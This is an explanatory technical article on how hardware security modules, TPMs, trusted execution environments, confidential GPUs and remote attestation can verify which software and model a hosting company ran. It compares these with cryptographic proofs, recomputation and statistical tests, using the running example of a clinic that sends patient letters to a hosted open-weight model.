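# Hardware security modules, trusted execution environments and chip attestation for verifying AI computations and identities

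## What security hardware does and what an attestation says

Security hardware consists of chips and devices that keep secrets, and sometimes whole programs, out of reach of the people who own or run the machine around them. Banks have used such devices to protect PINs and payment keys since the 1970s. Newer kinds can also record which software a computer has loaded and sign a statement of that record, called an attestation. Someone elsewhere can check the attestation to learn what the computer was running without relying on the operator's word.

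Attestation matters to customers of hosted AI because they see very little of what happens to their data. For example, a clinic might send patient letters to an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) that a hosting company runs on its own servers. These servers contain GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in AI. The company promises that it runs the model it advertises and keeps no copies of the letters, but the clinic sees only the text it sends and the text it gets back. If the clinic asks for logs, they come from the same software it has doubts about. Sokolov's *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes the same problem with records of what AI agents did.

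### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and any change to the file, however small, gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so two parties can check whether they have the same file by comparing hashes.

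The owner of a digital signature key pair uses the private key, which is kept secret, to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key signed exactly this message. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given party. Certificates can form a chain, in which a chip maker's main key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs one for the key inside a single chip. Someone who starts with only the maker's main public key can then check each certificate in turn, down to the one for that chip.

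Every chain of trust starts with a component that people accept without further proof. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), published in 2023 by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls this component a root of trust. Somebody has to vouch for it because nothing beneath it produces evidence about it. In practice it is usually a key that the manufacturer fuses into the chip.

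### Devices that guard keys

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device, often a card or a rack unit in a data centre, that uses keys on request without releasing them. When a program submits a document, the HSM signs it internally and returns only the signature. An intruder who takes over the server can request signatures during the intrusion but cannot extract the key. Because the HSM signs whatever an authorised caller submits, its signature is evidence that the key was used, but not evidence about the software that made the request.

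A secure element does the same job on a small chip inside a phone, camera or computer. A camera with a secure element can sign each photograph as it takes it.

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component in most business computers and many servers, also holds keys, and it has a set of registers that record what the machine loads as it starts. On request, it signs the contents of the registers, producing a signed statement called a quote. It does not protect the programs themselves, which run in ordinary memory where an administrator can read them. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM does not inspect the machine on its own and that another component has to supply the values, so a verifier needs confidence in that component too.

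None of these devices is enough for the clinic. Even if a TPM shows that the server started with the expected software, the hosting company's staff could still read patient letters from its memory.

### Processors that guard running programs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and from the operator who controls it. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a short guide for people who secure AI systems, the processor encrypts data before writing them to memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. Researchers have broken TEEs with circuit boards wired between processor and memory, so the guide overstates their security when it repeats a vendor's claim that such hardware is tamper-proof against physical access.

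With Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a developer places only the sensitive part of an application in a protected region called an enclave. The processor blocks access from everything else, including the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server among several virtual machines. Keeping the enclave small leaves less code to inspect, but the developer has to design or rewrite the application around it.

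A confidential virtual machine puts the boundary around an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is SEV-SNP; RAND's guide lists related products from Arm, IBM and Amazon Web Services. Intel describes TDX as isolating the virtual machine from the hypervisor and from any other software on the platform outside a protected machine. Existing programs run in it with little or no change, which is a large part of its appeal to cloud companies. But a verifier who wants to know what could access the patient letters has to account for an operating system kernel, its libraries and every service that starts with it, whereas an enclave might have held only a few thousand lines of code.

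A language model does most of its computing on the GPU, which neither Intel's nor AMD's processor TEE covers by itself. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode for data-centre GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In this mode the GPU blocks the host's access to its memory, exchanges only encrypted data with the confidential virtual machine, and signs an attestation of its firmware and settings. On Hopper the data pass through a staging area in ordinary memory, and the encrypting and copying take time. A later design called TEE-IO lets the virtual machine and the GPU exchange data directly over a protected link.

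Intel calls its implementation of TEE-IO TDX Connect. In 2025 Intel wrote that its Xeon 6 processors supported TDX Connect, but that operating systems and devices would probably not be ready until later that year. It also wrote that NVIDIA planned TEE-IO for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. In October 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* still listed TDX Connect as a planned addition for which Intel had given no date. The clinic should ask its host which design it uses rather than infer it from the GPU model.

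### How a measurement register works

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of software or settings that the hardware records when the machine loads them. A server loads a great many items and a security chip has little storage, so the chip folds all the hashes into one register by a simple rule:

new = hash(old, hash(component))

The register starts from a fixed value, usually zero, when the machine powers on. Software can only "extend" it by submitting the hash of the next component, and the chip then applies the rule. No command lets software write a value of its choice into the register.

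Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses three-digit numbers. Each step multiplies the old value by 37, adds a component's hash, and keeps the last three digits. The firmware has the hash 412, the bootloader (the small program that starts the operating system) has 095, and the kernel has 733. In the right-hand column, somebody has altered only the bootloader, and its hash is now 096.

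| Component loaded | Original files | Altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 000 | 000 |
| Firmware | 0 × 37 + 412 → 412 | 0 × 37 + 412 → 412 |
| Bootloader | 412 × 37 + 95 = 15,339 → 339 | 412 × 37 + 96 = 15,340 → 340 |
| Kernel | 339 × 37 + 733 = 13,276 → 276 | 340 × 37 + 733 = 13,313 → 313 |

The kernel is identical in both columns, but the register ends at 313 instead of 276 because each value depends on everything loaded before it. The order also matters, so loading the three original files with the kernel before the bootloader gives 244.

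An attacker who has altered the bootloader could defeat the toy rule by loading a fourth item with the hash 695, which brings the register back to 276 because 313 × 37 + 695 is 12,276. With SHA-256, the attacker would have to find an input that produces a chosen output, which nobody can do in practice. The security of the whole record depends on this property of the hash.

The register also has to receive correct hashes. Usually, each piece of software measures the next before starting it, so code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the kernel. Birkholz and colleagues stress that the bootloader must not be able to change what the earlier stage recorded about it. The register prevents this. An altered bootloader could submit a false hash for the kernel, but its own hash is already in the register by the time it runs, and it cannot remove that hash.

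A reader can learn little from the final number alone, so the server normally sends a log of the components with it. The checker repeats the calculation from the log and sees whether the result matches the signed value. Confidential virtual machines work on the same principle, but the process starts with the processor measuring the machine's initial contents before letting it run. TDX also provides four registers that software inside the virtual machine can extend afterwards.

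### From request to verdict

RFC 9334 defines the terms engineers use for the parties to an attestation. It is a non-binding, informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself, here the hosting company's server. The verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party, here the clinic, acts on the verifier's result. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches that the attester's hardware can sign evidence properly, typically by issuing a certificate for the chip's key. Somebody must also supply the reference values, which are the measurements the verifier compares the evidence against.

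For a server with Intel TDX, the exchange runs roughly as IBM's *ビットとバイトを超えて* ("Beyond Bits and Bytes") sets it out for IBM's own cloud:

1. The clinic's software sends the server a nonce, a fresh random number.
2. A program inside the confidential virtual machine requests a report from the TDX module, Intel code that runs in a protected processor mode and manages these machines. The report contains the measurements and the nonce.
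3. A component on the host called the Quoting Enclave signs the report with an attestation key, the private key reserved for signing attestations.
4. The server returns the signed quote, and the clinic passes it to a verifier.
5. The verifier checks the quote and reports its result.
6. The clinic applies its own rules to the result and, if satisfied, sends the letters.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) divides step 5, the most substantial step, into three checks: the signature traces back to the processor maker's certificates, the measurement matches a reference value that the checker accepts, and the nonce is fresh. The GPU signs a separate report that needs the same checks. A composite attestation covers both reports in one check.

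Sokolov tested the separate checks in a small experiment on an emulated TPM, with a stand-in hash for an AI model in one of the registers. An unchanged system with a fresh nonce passed. When Sokolov put a different model hash into the register, the signature remained valid but the comparison with the reference value failed, so a clinic that checked only the signature would have accepted the wrong model. An old quote replayed against a new nonce failed the freshness check. Verification also rejected a forged record of the agent's output attached to a genuine quote, because the signed data included a hash of the real output. Since the TPM was emulated, the experiment can show only that the protocol's logic holds together, not that any chip resists tampering.

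In the exchange above, the clinic receives raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier, which RFC 9334 calls the background-check model. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to a verifier in advance, receives a signed result and shows it to many customers. Customers then don't need to contact a verifier themselves, but the result may be some hours old. The verifier can be offline in either model, so the clinic has to decide beforehand whether letters will then wait or go out unprotected.

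One organisation may fill several roles. A clinic with the skills can be its own verifier. If the hosting company runs the verifier for its own servers and the clinic cannot check it independently, the clinic again has to trust the company's word.

### Identified software and good software

A measurement identifies software but does not show whether the software is trustworthy. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that attestation can show that a system is in a good state "for some value of 'good'". If the hosting company's system image contains a program that copies every patient letter to a disk, and the reference value describes that image, the attestation will pass all the checks. So someone must have examined the code and confirmed that it produces the expected hash.

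Bicakci, who designed a system for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications, makes the same distinction for AI. The system lets an auditor confirm that the approved model and scoring rubric processed the applicant's unaltered submission, but this does not show whether the score was fair.

Measurements also describe software only as it was when loaded. A kernel with a security flaw has the same hash before and after an intruder exploits the flaw, and an outdated version still passes verification until the verifier removes its hash from the list of accepted values. Attestation doesn't cover files that were never measured. If the server reads the model's parameters from a disk without hashing them, the clinic has evidence about the program that runs the model but not the model itself. Sokolov concedes that the procedure shifts trust without removing it, since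 the clinic now depends on the chip maker's endorsements and the verifier's independence.

"Attestation" also has a looser sense. RAND's guide applies it to assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which a chip cannot measure by hashing a file.

### From TPMs to confidential virtual machines

The TPM came first. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, published its specifications in the early 2000s and designed it around the start-up of a whole computer. SGX followed in Intel's consumer processors in 2015 and protected code while it ran. According to an answer to the user wydx on Intel's support forum, SGX reached servers with the Xeon E processors in 2018, and larger multi-socket machines with the third generation of Xeon Scalable.

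AMD's SEV technology of 2017 meanwhile took a different approach and instead encrypted the memory of whole virtual machines. SEV-SNP later added defences against a hypervisor that tampers with that memory. Intel responded with TDX, which appeared with the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable and has been included in every Xeon generation since. Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023), surveying TDX at IBM Research, count SGX among its building blocks. When TDX launched, SecurityWeek reported that Intel was presenting it as an additional choice and not as a replacement for SGX. On an undated support page, Intel said it had "no plans to deprecate" SGX on the supported Xeon Scalable processors.

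In October 2026 Intel announced that Diamond Rapids, its upcoming Xeon generation, will be the last with SGX. Diamond Rapids should reach data centres in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' comes with up to 256 P-cores*. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s and concentrate on TDX, which it considers easier to deploy and scale. Both technologies have had security holes, but Tom's Hardware notes that Intel did not give security as a reason for the decision. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets the decision as an implicit admission, after nine years, that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies.

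The retirement of SGX also affects TDX, because the Quoting Enclave that signs TDX attestations is an SGX enclave. Xeons after Diamond Rapids will therefore need another way to sign them. Intel has promised improved attestation for TDX but has given no date, and people who maintain verifiers for today's quotes will probably have to change those verifiers.

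## Deciding what must be proved, to whom and at what cost

An attestation covers only what the hardware measured, so before asking for one, a buyer should write down the claim it has to support and who might try to fake it. Otherwise, a clinic worried that its host had swapped in a cheaper model could end up with valid evidence about the server's operating system instead.

### Four claims that need different evidence

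People who talk about verified AI often treat four different claims as one. An attestation most directly supports the claim that *this code ran*. The claim that *this model ran* also requires a measurement of the model's weights (its trained parameters).

The claim that *this output came from it* is about a single reply. A server can run the right program and the right model while some replies come from a cheaper machine behind the same address, so the evidence must link each reply to the program that produced it. A signature is enough to prove that *this party holds the key*, but it is not evidence for the other three claims.

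A dishonest provider can save money by violating one of these claims while proving another. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists common ways to do it: routing requests to a smaller model, storing the weights with fewer bits (quantization), skipping layers, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation, changing the hidden instructions or returning a cached answer to a similar request. A proof that the right code ran would reveal changed instructions if they were part of the measured software, but it would not detect a switch to a smaller model.

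Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, make similar distinctions for AI agents, which are AI programs that act on someone's behalf. They separate the identities of the model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the individual running process, and the person who authorised it. A credential for the process shows that the other party is a trusted program but not what it will do next, and the same weights can give different outputs for the same input.

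The proof needed also depends on who will check it. The clinic can choose a nonce, check the answer and only then send a letter. A regulator who asks a year later must rely on the clinic's records of that exchange or on evidence that anyone can check at any time. Solberg (2026), whose system *Sable* proves a language model's output mathematically, considers such lasting, public checking the main advantage of cryptographic proofs.

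### The clinic's claim

Suppose the clinic sends 1,000 letters a day to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters. Each letter, with instructions and earlier records, comes to about 4,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), and each reply to about 500. The hosting company runs the model on an Intel server with TDX and one NVIDIA Blackwell GPU. The clinic can then write its claim in one sentence:

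> A program whose code the clinic's adviser has examined ran the published Qwen2.5-32B weights to produce the reply to every letter. Neither the hosting company's software nor its administrators could read any letter or change any reply.

This sentence contains the claims about code, model and output. It also depends on the claim about the key, since the clinic must know that the key encrypting its connection belongs to the examined program, not an impostor. The claim does not cover whether the reply is medically sound, which no chip could establish.

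### Who might cheat

The table lists six adversaries and which of them each kind of hardware is designed to resist. But researchers have defeated some of these protections with physical equipment, as a later section explains.

| Adversary | HSM or secure element | TPM | Confidential virtual machine | GPU in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker who breaks into the server | Cannot copy the key, but can use it | Leaves a record if start-up files change | Resists, unless the flaw is in the protected software | Resists, with the same exception |
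| Other tenant on the same machine | Cannot copy the key | No isolation | Resists | Resists |
| Operator's software and administrators | Cannot copy the key, but can use it | Leaves a record if start-up files change | Resists | Resists |
| Operator with physical access | Resists | Partly, for its own keys | Partly | Partly |
| Chip maker | No | No | No | No |
| State that can compel the operator or the maker | No | No | No | No |

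How much protection a GPU offers depends on its generation. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. They write that Blackwell encrypts both, although at the time they found no cloud company offering it in confidential mode.

The chip maker can defeat the checks in every column because it certifies the keys they depend on, and it could certify a device that signs false measurements. A state that can compel the maker has the same power. If it can compel only the operator, it can do what an operator with physical access can do, probably with better equipment. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that against such adversaries, attestations from inside a data centre they control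 are probably not enough on their own. It suggests adding outside measurements, such as sensors that record power consumption.

The clinic mostly fears curious staff, intruders and a host that cuts corners. It can reasonably trust Intel and NVIDIA, and ask the host who may enter the server room.

### Mathematical proofs

Cryptographic proofs are an alternative to TEEs for checking a computation. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds it to one set of weights. With each reply, it sends a proof that these weights produced the text from the given prompt. The customer can check the proof without running the model or trusting any chip. If the proof also hides the weights from the customer, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

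Until recently such proofs were too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an earlier system, at 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which proved replies from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as ordinary serving, and 94 times as long at the heaviest load.

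FlashProve would not suit the clinic. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that it is limited to 1,024 tokens and to mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token. Solberg adds that each proof checks a single token by default.

Sable does cover the clinic's model. On one Blackwell GPU, it took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token sequence through all of Qwen2.5-32B, about 50 times as long as running the model on that sequence. For 16,384 tokens, proving took 41 times as long. The proof is about 135 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. It is not zero-knowledge, which does little harm when the weights are public. However, a proof that covers several requests reveals all of their prompts to everyone who checks it, so the host could not safely combine letters from different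 clinics in one proof.

Exact proofs also require changing the model. They need a function with exactly one right answer, but ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the order of operations. Solberg therefore built an integer version of the model, which the host has to serve. On a standard text test, the integer version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions.

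Song tries to avoid this by letting the server run normally and checking random samples of its computation within rounding tolerances. This gives a weaker guarantee, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. So far the prototype has completed such a proof for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, which took 450 seconds of GPU time.

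### Repeating the computation

Someone else can check an answer by running the same prompt and comparing the results, provided they are honest and have the weights, the full prompt and the random seed the server used to generate the answer. Song notes that customers of closed models never have all three. The clinic could have them, since its model is public.

*Hawkeye* (2026) explains that two honest runs of the same computation can give slightly different numbers on different GPUs, or even on the same GPU with a different schedule of operations, and that the differences accumulate. *EigenAI* (2026) avoids this by controlling the software so that every run matches bit for bit. Other methods accept small differences and look for large ones. *DiFR* (2025) fixes the random seed and measures how much the reply differs from a reference run. It distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the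 original almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output. *TOPLOC* compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal values and made no errors in its tests.

Checking a reply can take much less computation than generating it. A model writes its reply one token at a time, but a checker who already has the reply can process all of it in one pass. In Solberg's measurements, a common serving program read a 4,096-token prompt in 0.46 seconds, whereas writing 512 tokens at its single-request speed would take about 20 seconds. *VeriLLM* (2025) estimates that checking takes about 1% of the original computation. It also warns that checkers who expect everyone to be honest may collect their fee without checking.

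The clinic's obstacle is that the second machine would have to see the letters. If the clinic had a trusted machine able to run the model, it would hardly need the hosting company. The clinic could avoid this problem by checking only letters about invented patients.

### Statistical tests of the replies

A customer can also send test questions and check whether the answers look like those of the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on commercial services. It correctly passed all 26 plain honest services, even though honest hosts run the same model in many different ways. It needed a few hundred requests, cents in fees and a few minutes of GPU time to catch providers that diverted 10% of requests to another model. *KBF* (2026) instead stores a reference model's answers to questions at the edge of its knowledge. Across 16 commercial services, it caught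 all 155 substitutions that would have saved the provider money, and it raised no false alarms on 16 honest controls.

Song argues that substitution at low rates is undetectable from visible text alone. The *API-TAIL* result limits that argument because it shows that a 10% substitution rate is detectable, though catching a provider that swaps one reply in a thousand would take a far longer test. These tests assume that the reference is trustworthy and that the host treats test questions like any others. They work for a model of any size but give no evidence about any particular letter.

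### What confidential mode costs

Proofs, recomputation and statistical tests are not enough for the clinic, because none of them stops the hosting company from reading the letters. A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the customer, but the host that computes it works on the letters in plain text. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting them, would keep the letters hidden from the host, but Chrapek and colleagues put its overhead at up to 10,000 times, with minutes needed for simple image recognition. A TEE also keeps the letters hidden, with an overhead of a few percent if the software suits it.

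*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. Asad and Grunseid work at the company Confidential.ai and assumed the hardware was secure. On one Intel server with eight B200 GPUs, they ran the same model files from the same disks with TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode on, and then with both off. They did not measure how long it takes to perform attestation or start a protected machine.

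| Workload | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard serving software | 34–39% |
| One GPU, patched software, ten request shapes | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| Same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Same model on eight GPUs, replies of only 256 tokens | 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% more time per step at 16-bit precision |

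The GPU computes at almost its normal speed in confidential mode. The extra time goes to encrypted transfers between the processor and GPU and between GPUs. Each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In one test, a serving program issued about 185 commands per generation step, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5. Software can record the commands and replay them as one, which cut the slowdown from 2.4 times to 1.04 times in a synthetic test.

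The 34–39% loss has a different cause. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread removed nearly all of the loss, so the clinic's host should be able to say whether it runs patched software.

When several GPUs work together, encryption slows their shared operations by about 10%. Short replies slow down the most because processing the prompt requires heavy traffic between GPUs, and a long reply spreads that delay over more tokens.

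Earlier H100 studies report different slowdowns because data crossed the encrypted link more often in some than in others. Chrapek and colleagues kept one 7-billion-parameter model loaded and lost 4–8% of throughput. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, made one GPU switch between three models, and throughput without confidential mode was 45–70% higher. Every switch sent a full set of weights through encryption. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, against 51.6 without it. At those speeds, the clinic's model, stored at 8 bits per parameter, would take about nine seconds to load instead of less than one. The delay hardly matters if the model loads once a day, but it would if the host kept swapping models between customers.

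NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Its table for a 397-billion-parameter model on the B300, a later Blackwell GPU, shows throughput losses between 1.0% and 7.5%, depending on the load. That is close to the range Asad and Grunseid found on well-configured machines.

### The clinic's bill

Solberg's tests give a base price for the clinic's 1,000 letters. A common serving program ran an 8-bit Qwen2.5-32B on one Blackwell GPU, handling 32 requests at a time, with prompts and replies about as long as the clinic's. Each request took 1.4 seconds of GPU time, so the letters would take about 23 minutes and cost $0.97 at the public rate of $2.50 per GPU-hour that Solberg uses.

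If the slowdowns on the B200 carry over to this GPU, patched software would add about 7 cents a day in the worst case. Standard software with the 39% loss would add about 62 cents. Proving every letter with Sable would cost at least $64 a day and take more than 25 GPU-hours, so one GPU could not keep up. Proving letters four at a time would reduce this to about $44 and 18 GPU-hours. The clinic would also have to download about 140 gigabytes of proofs a day.

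| Method | What the clinic has to assume | Cost | Model sizes | Keeps letters from the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | Sound chips and keys from Intel and NVIDIA | 1–7% if well configured | Tested up to 397 billion parameters on eight GPUs | Yes |
| Cryptographic proof | Sound cryptography, and a host that serves the integer model | Roughly 40–95 times the inference | 32 billion parameters, or 400 billion with short prompts | No |
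| Repeating the computation | An honest checker with the weights, prompts and seed | About 1% up to a full second run | Any the checker can run | No |
| Statistical test | A good reference, and a host that doesn't recognise tests | Cents and a few GPU-minutes per test | Any | No |

The TEE row also has an upper limit on model size. According to the *AViD Workshop 2026* report, current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. A clinic that only needs a 7-billion-parameter model might not need a GPU at all. Chrapek and colleagues ran one on Intel processors with TDX or SGX and lost under 10% of throughput. At small batch sizes, the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token. Without a GPU, the clinic also doesn't have to trust NVIDIA.

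These sums cover only GPU time. A host may charge more for a confidential machine, and a GPU reserved for the clinic around the clock would cost $60 a day, far more than any slowdown would add. The adviser's time to examine the code, and re-examine it after each update, will probably cost more than the encryption. Statistical tests are cheap enough for the clinic to run one every month alongside the TEE, using letters about invented patients. This would check the model without relying on the chips.

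## Checking the evidence from a processor and a GPU

The clinic's host uses an Intel server with TDX and one Blackwell GPU, so the clinic's engineer receives a signed quote from the processor and a signed report from the GPU. The engineer checks the signatures first, because an attacker could have written anything into a file whose signature fails. The engineer then checks the patch level, settings, measurements and nonce. Even when both files pass, the engineer still has to establish that the GPU in one file is attached to the virtual machine in the other.

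### Intel's chain of keys

Intel fuses two secret keys into each processor. It keeps a copy of the root provisioning key in an HSM, but no copy of the root seal key. The later keys all depend on these two, as CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) sets out. The security company tested a confidential virtual machine with TDX and an H100 on Google Cloud and found the chain working as Intel documents it:

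1. Intel's root certificate, which the engineer should get from Intel and not from the host, signs the certificate of an intermediate authority.
2. The intermediate authority signs a certificate for the provisioning certification key (PCK), which belongs to one processor.
3. The PCK signs the attestation key, which the Quoting Enclave derives from the root seal key.
4. The attestation key signs the quote.

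The engineer can check all four links alone after downloading revocation lists and patch information from Intel. The engineer can also send the quote to Intel's Trust Authority, an online verifier that returns a signed token with its findings. CENSUS tried both ways. Using the token saves work, but the engineer has to trust the service as well, and still has to check the token's signature and compare its fields with the original quote. During its tests, CENSUS found a non-malicious bug, which it reported to Intel and cites as a reason not to skip the comparison.

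Intel issues the PCK's certificate without the processor sending it a public key, because it can calculate the key pair from its copy of the root provisioning key. Intel could therefore certify an attestation key that no chip holds and sign an invented quote, and the chain would still verify. CENSUS considers this unlikely.

### What the processor's evidence contains

AMD's SEV-SNP report answers mostly the same questions as Intel's quote under different names.

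| What the engineer wants to know | Intel TDX quote | AMD SEV-SNP report |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the machine at launch | MRTD | MEASUREMENT |
| Software loaded afterwards | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | No field |
| Whether the host can debug the machine | Debug bit in the attributes | Debug bit in the guest policy |
| Version of the maker's own protective code | MRSEAM and security version numbers | Firmware and microcode version numbers |
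| Data the machine supplied with its request | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes |

The debug bit is worth checking early because, if it is on, the host can read the virtual machine's memory through debugging commands, yet the processor still signs a valid quote. MRTD usually covers the virtual machine's firmware, and the RTMRs are four registers that later software extends. MRSEAM is the measurement of the TDX module. The last field usually contains the nonce, or a hash of the nonce and other data. The clinic uses it to tie the quote to its own request and, as the next section explains, to its connection.

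The engineer needs a reference value for each measurement, and some are easier to get than others. CENSUS built a test image from Ubuntu 24.04, with the kernel, its start-up files and its settings in a single file, and calculated the expected register values in advance. RTMR1 matched exactly. RTMR0 varies with events during start-up, and the testers did not try to predict it. They could reproduce MRTD, which measures Google's firmware, with a tool from Google. Google does not publish the firmware's source code, so a customer can confirm that the machine started with that firmware but cannot examine what it does.

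The testers rebuilt Intel's Quoting Enclave from source and got the same measurement as Intel's signed copy. In April 2025, they found no published way to do this for the TDX module, so a customer had to take Intel's word for the MRSEAM value. A related field, meant to identify the module's signer, was empty. Intel told the testers to expect this when Intel is the signer, so an engineer need not treat it as a failure.

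The clinic's host builds its own images, so the clinic can ask it for more. The clinic should request the source and build instructions for the firmware as well as the kernel, and have its adviser rebuild both.

### AMD's shorter chain

If the host used AMD servers, the engineer would have fewer links to check. AMD's secure processor, a small separate processor inside the chip, signs the reports itself, so there is no counterpart to the Quoting Enclave. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK). The VCEK signs the report.

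The chip calculates its signing key, the VCEK, from a fused secret and the version numbers of its firmware. A firmware update therefore changes the key, and a chip with old firmware cannot produce the key for newer firmware. The engineer reads the chip's identifier and version numbers from the report and downloads the matching certificate from AMD. Some cloud companies instead use a signing key that AMD issues to them, so the certificate identifies the company rather than the individual chip.

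SEV-SNP has no equivalent of the RTMRs. One common remedy is to put hashes of the kernel and its settings into the firmware before launch, so that the launch measurement covers them and the firmware will not load any other kernel. Another is to run a virtual TPM, a software version of a TPM, in a part of the virtual machine that the operating system cannot reach. With a virtual TPM, the engineer also has to check its quotes and confirm that AMD's report authenticates the key that signs them.

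### The GPU's report

NVIDIA publishes less about its design than the processor makers do. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, recovered the certificates and reports of an H100 by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's software. They found a chain of five certificates that runs from NVIDIA's root through a model certificate and a provisioner certificate to the device identity certificate, which belongs to a key that NVIDIA fuses into each GPU. That key signs the fifth certificate, which is for the attestation key. The GPU derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware gives a different key.

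The GPU supplies only two of these certificates. The driver, the program through which the operating system controls the GPU, supplies the other three, including the root. A compromised driver could supply a false root with a false chain beneath it, so NVIDIA's verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy.

The verifier then sends a nonce and receives the signed report. The report has 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings, along with the version numbers of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware). The verifier uses those version numbers to fetch two signed files from NVIDIA, called reference integrity manifests. One lists the accepted hashes for that driver release, and the other lists those for that VBIOS release. The verifier checks the manifests' signatures and compares the report's records with the accepted hashes. It also checks with NVIDIA's revocation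 service whether the company has withdrawn any of the certificates.

The driver manifest does not verify the driver itself. CENSUS points out that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver hands it, but the driver runs on the processor, where the GPU cannot measure it. A malicious driver could interfere with the keys that protect traffic to the GPU, and the GPU's report would still pass. The engineer has to check the driver through the processor's measurements. On Linux, a host can make those measurements cover the driver by using dm-verity, which checks the whole system disk against a single hash, and including that hash in a measured file.

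NVIDIA offers two verifiers. Its remote service, NRAS, checks a report and returns a signed token. The local verifier is a program that usually runs inside the confidential virtual machine. In its introduction to confidential computing on the H100, NVIDIA recommends the remote service and offers the local one for machines without an internet connection, warning that its revocation data may be stale. The clinic can trust a local verifier on the host's server only as far as the measurements cover it. The clinic could also run the local verifier on its own computer, if the host passes on the raw report. It would then check the report itself and rely on NVIDIA only for manifests and revocation answers.

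### Tying the two reports together

Intel (2026) documents a composite check in its Trust Authority service. A client program collects the TDX quote and the reports of up to eight GPUs and sends them in one request. Intel checks the quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS, and returns a token with both results. If NRAS is down, Intel issues no token, and the nonce can expire during a long delay, so the client must be able to retry. Intel can use a local verifier in place of NRAS, but it still gets its manifests and revocation answers from NVIDIA.

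When CENSUS tested Google Cloud, the composite check did not work because of compatibility problems, so the testers chained the two checks by hand. Their client verified the processor's quote, then connected to the same server and requested the GPU's result. The server, rather than the client, chose the GPU's nonce. An unknown server could reuse an old nonce to match an old report, which would make the GPU check useless. Letting the server choose is acceptable here because the client has already checked the code that chooses the nonce.

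Even with a composite token, the host can cheat. It can give the virtual machine an ordinary GPU, forward the clinic's nonce to a genuine confidential GPU in another building, and return that GPU's report. The quote and the report are both valid and fresh, but the patient letters go to the ordinary GPU, where the host can read them. Using the same nonce for both doesn't help, because the host can send any nonce to any GPU. The GPU's report describes the GPU's firmware and settings, not the virtual machine that uses it, and Intel's documentation allows for a GPU on a remote server.

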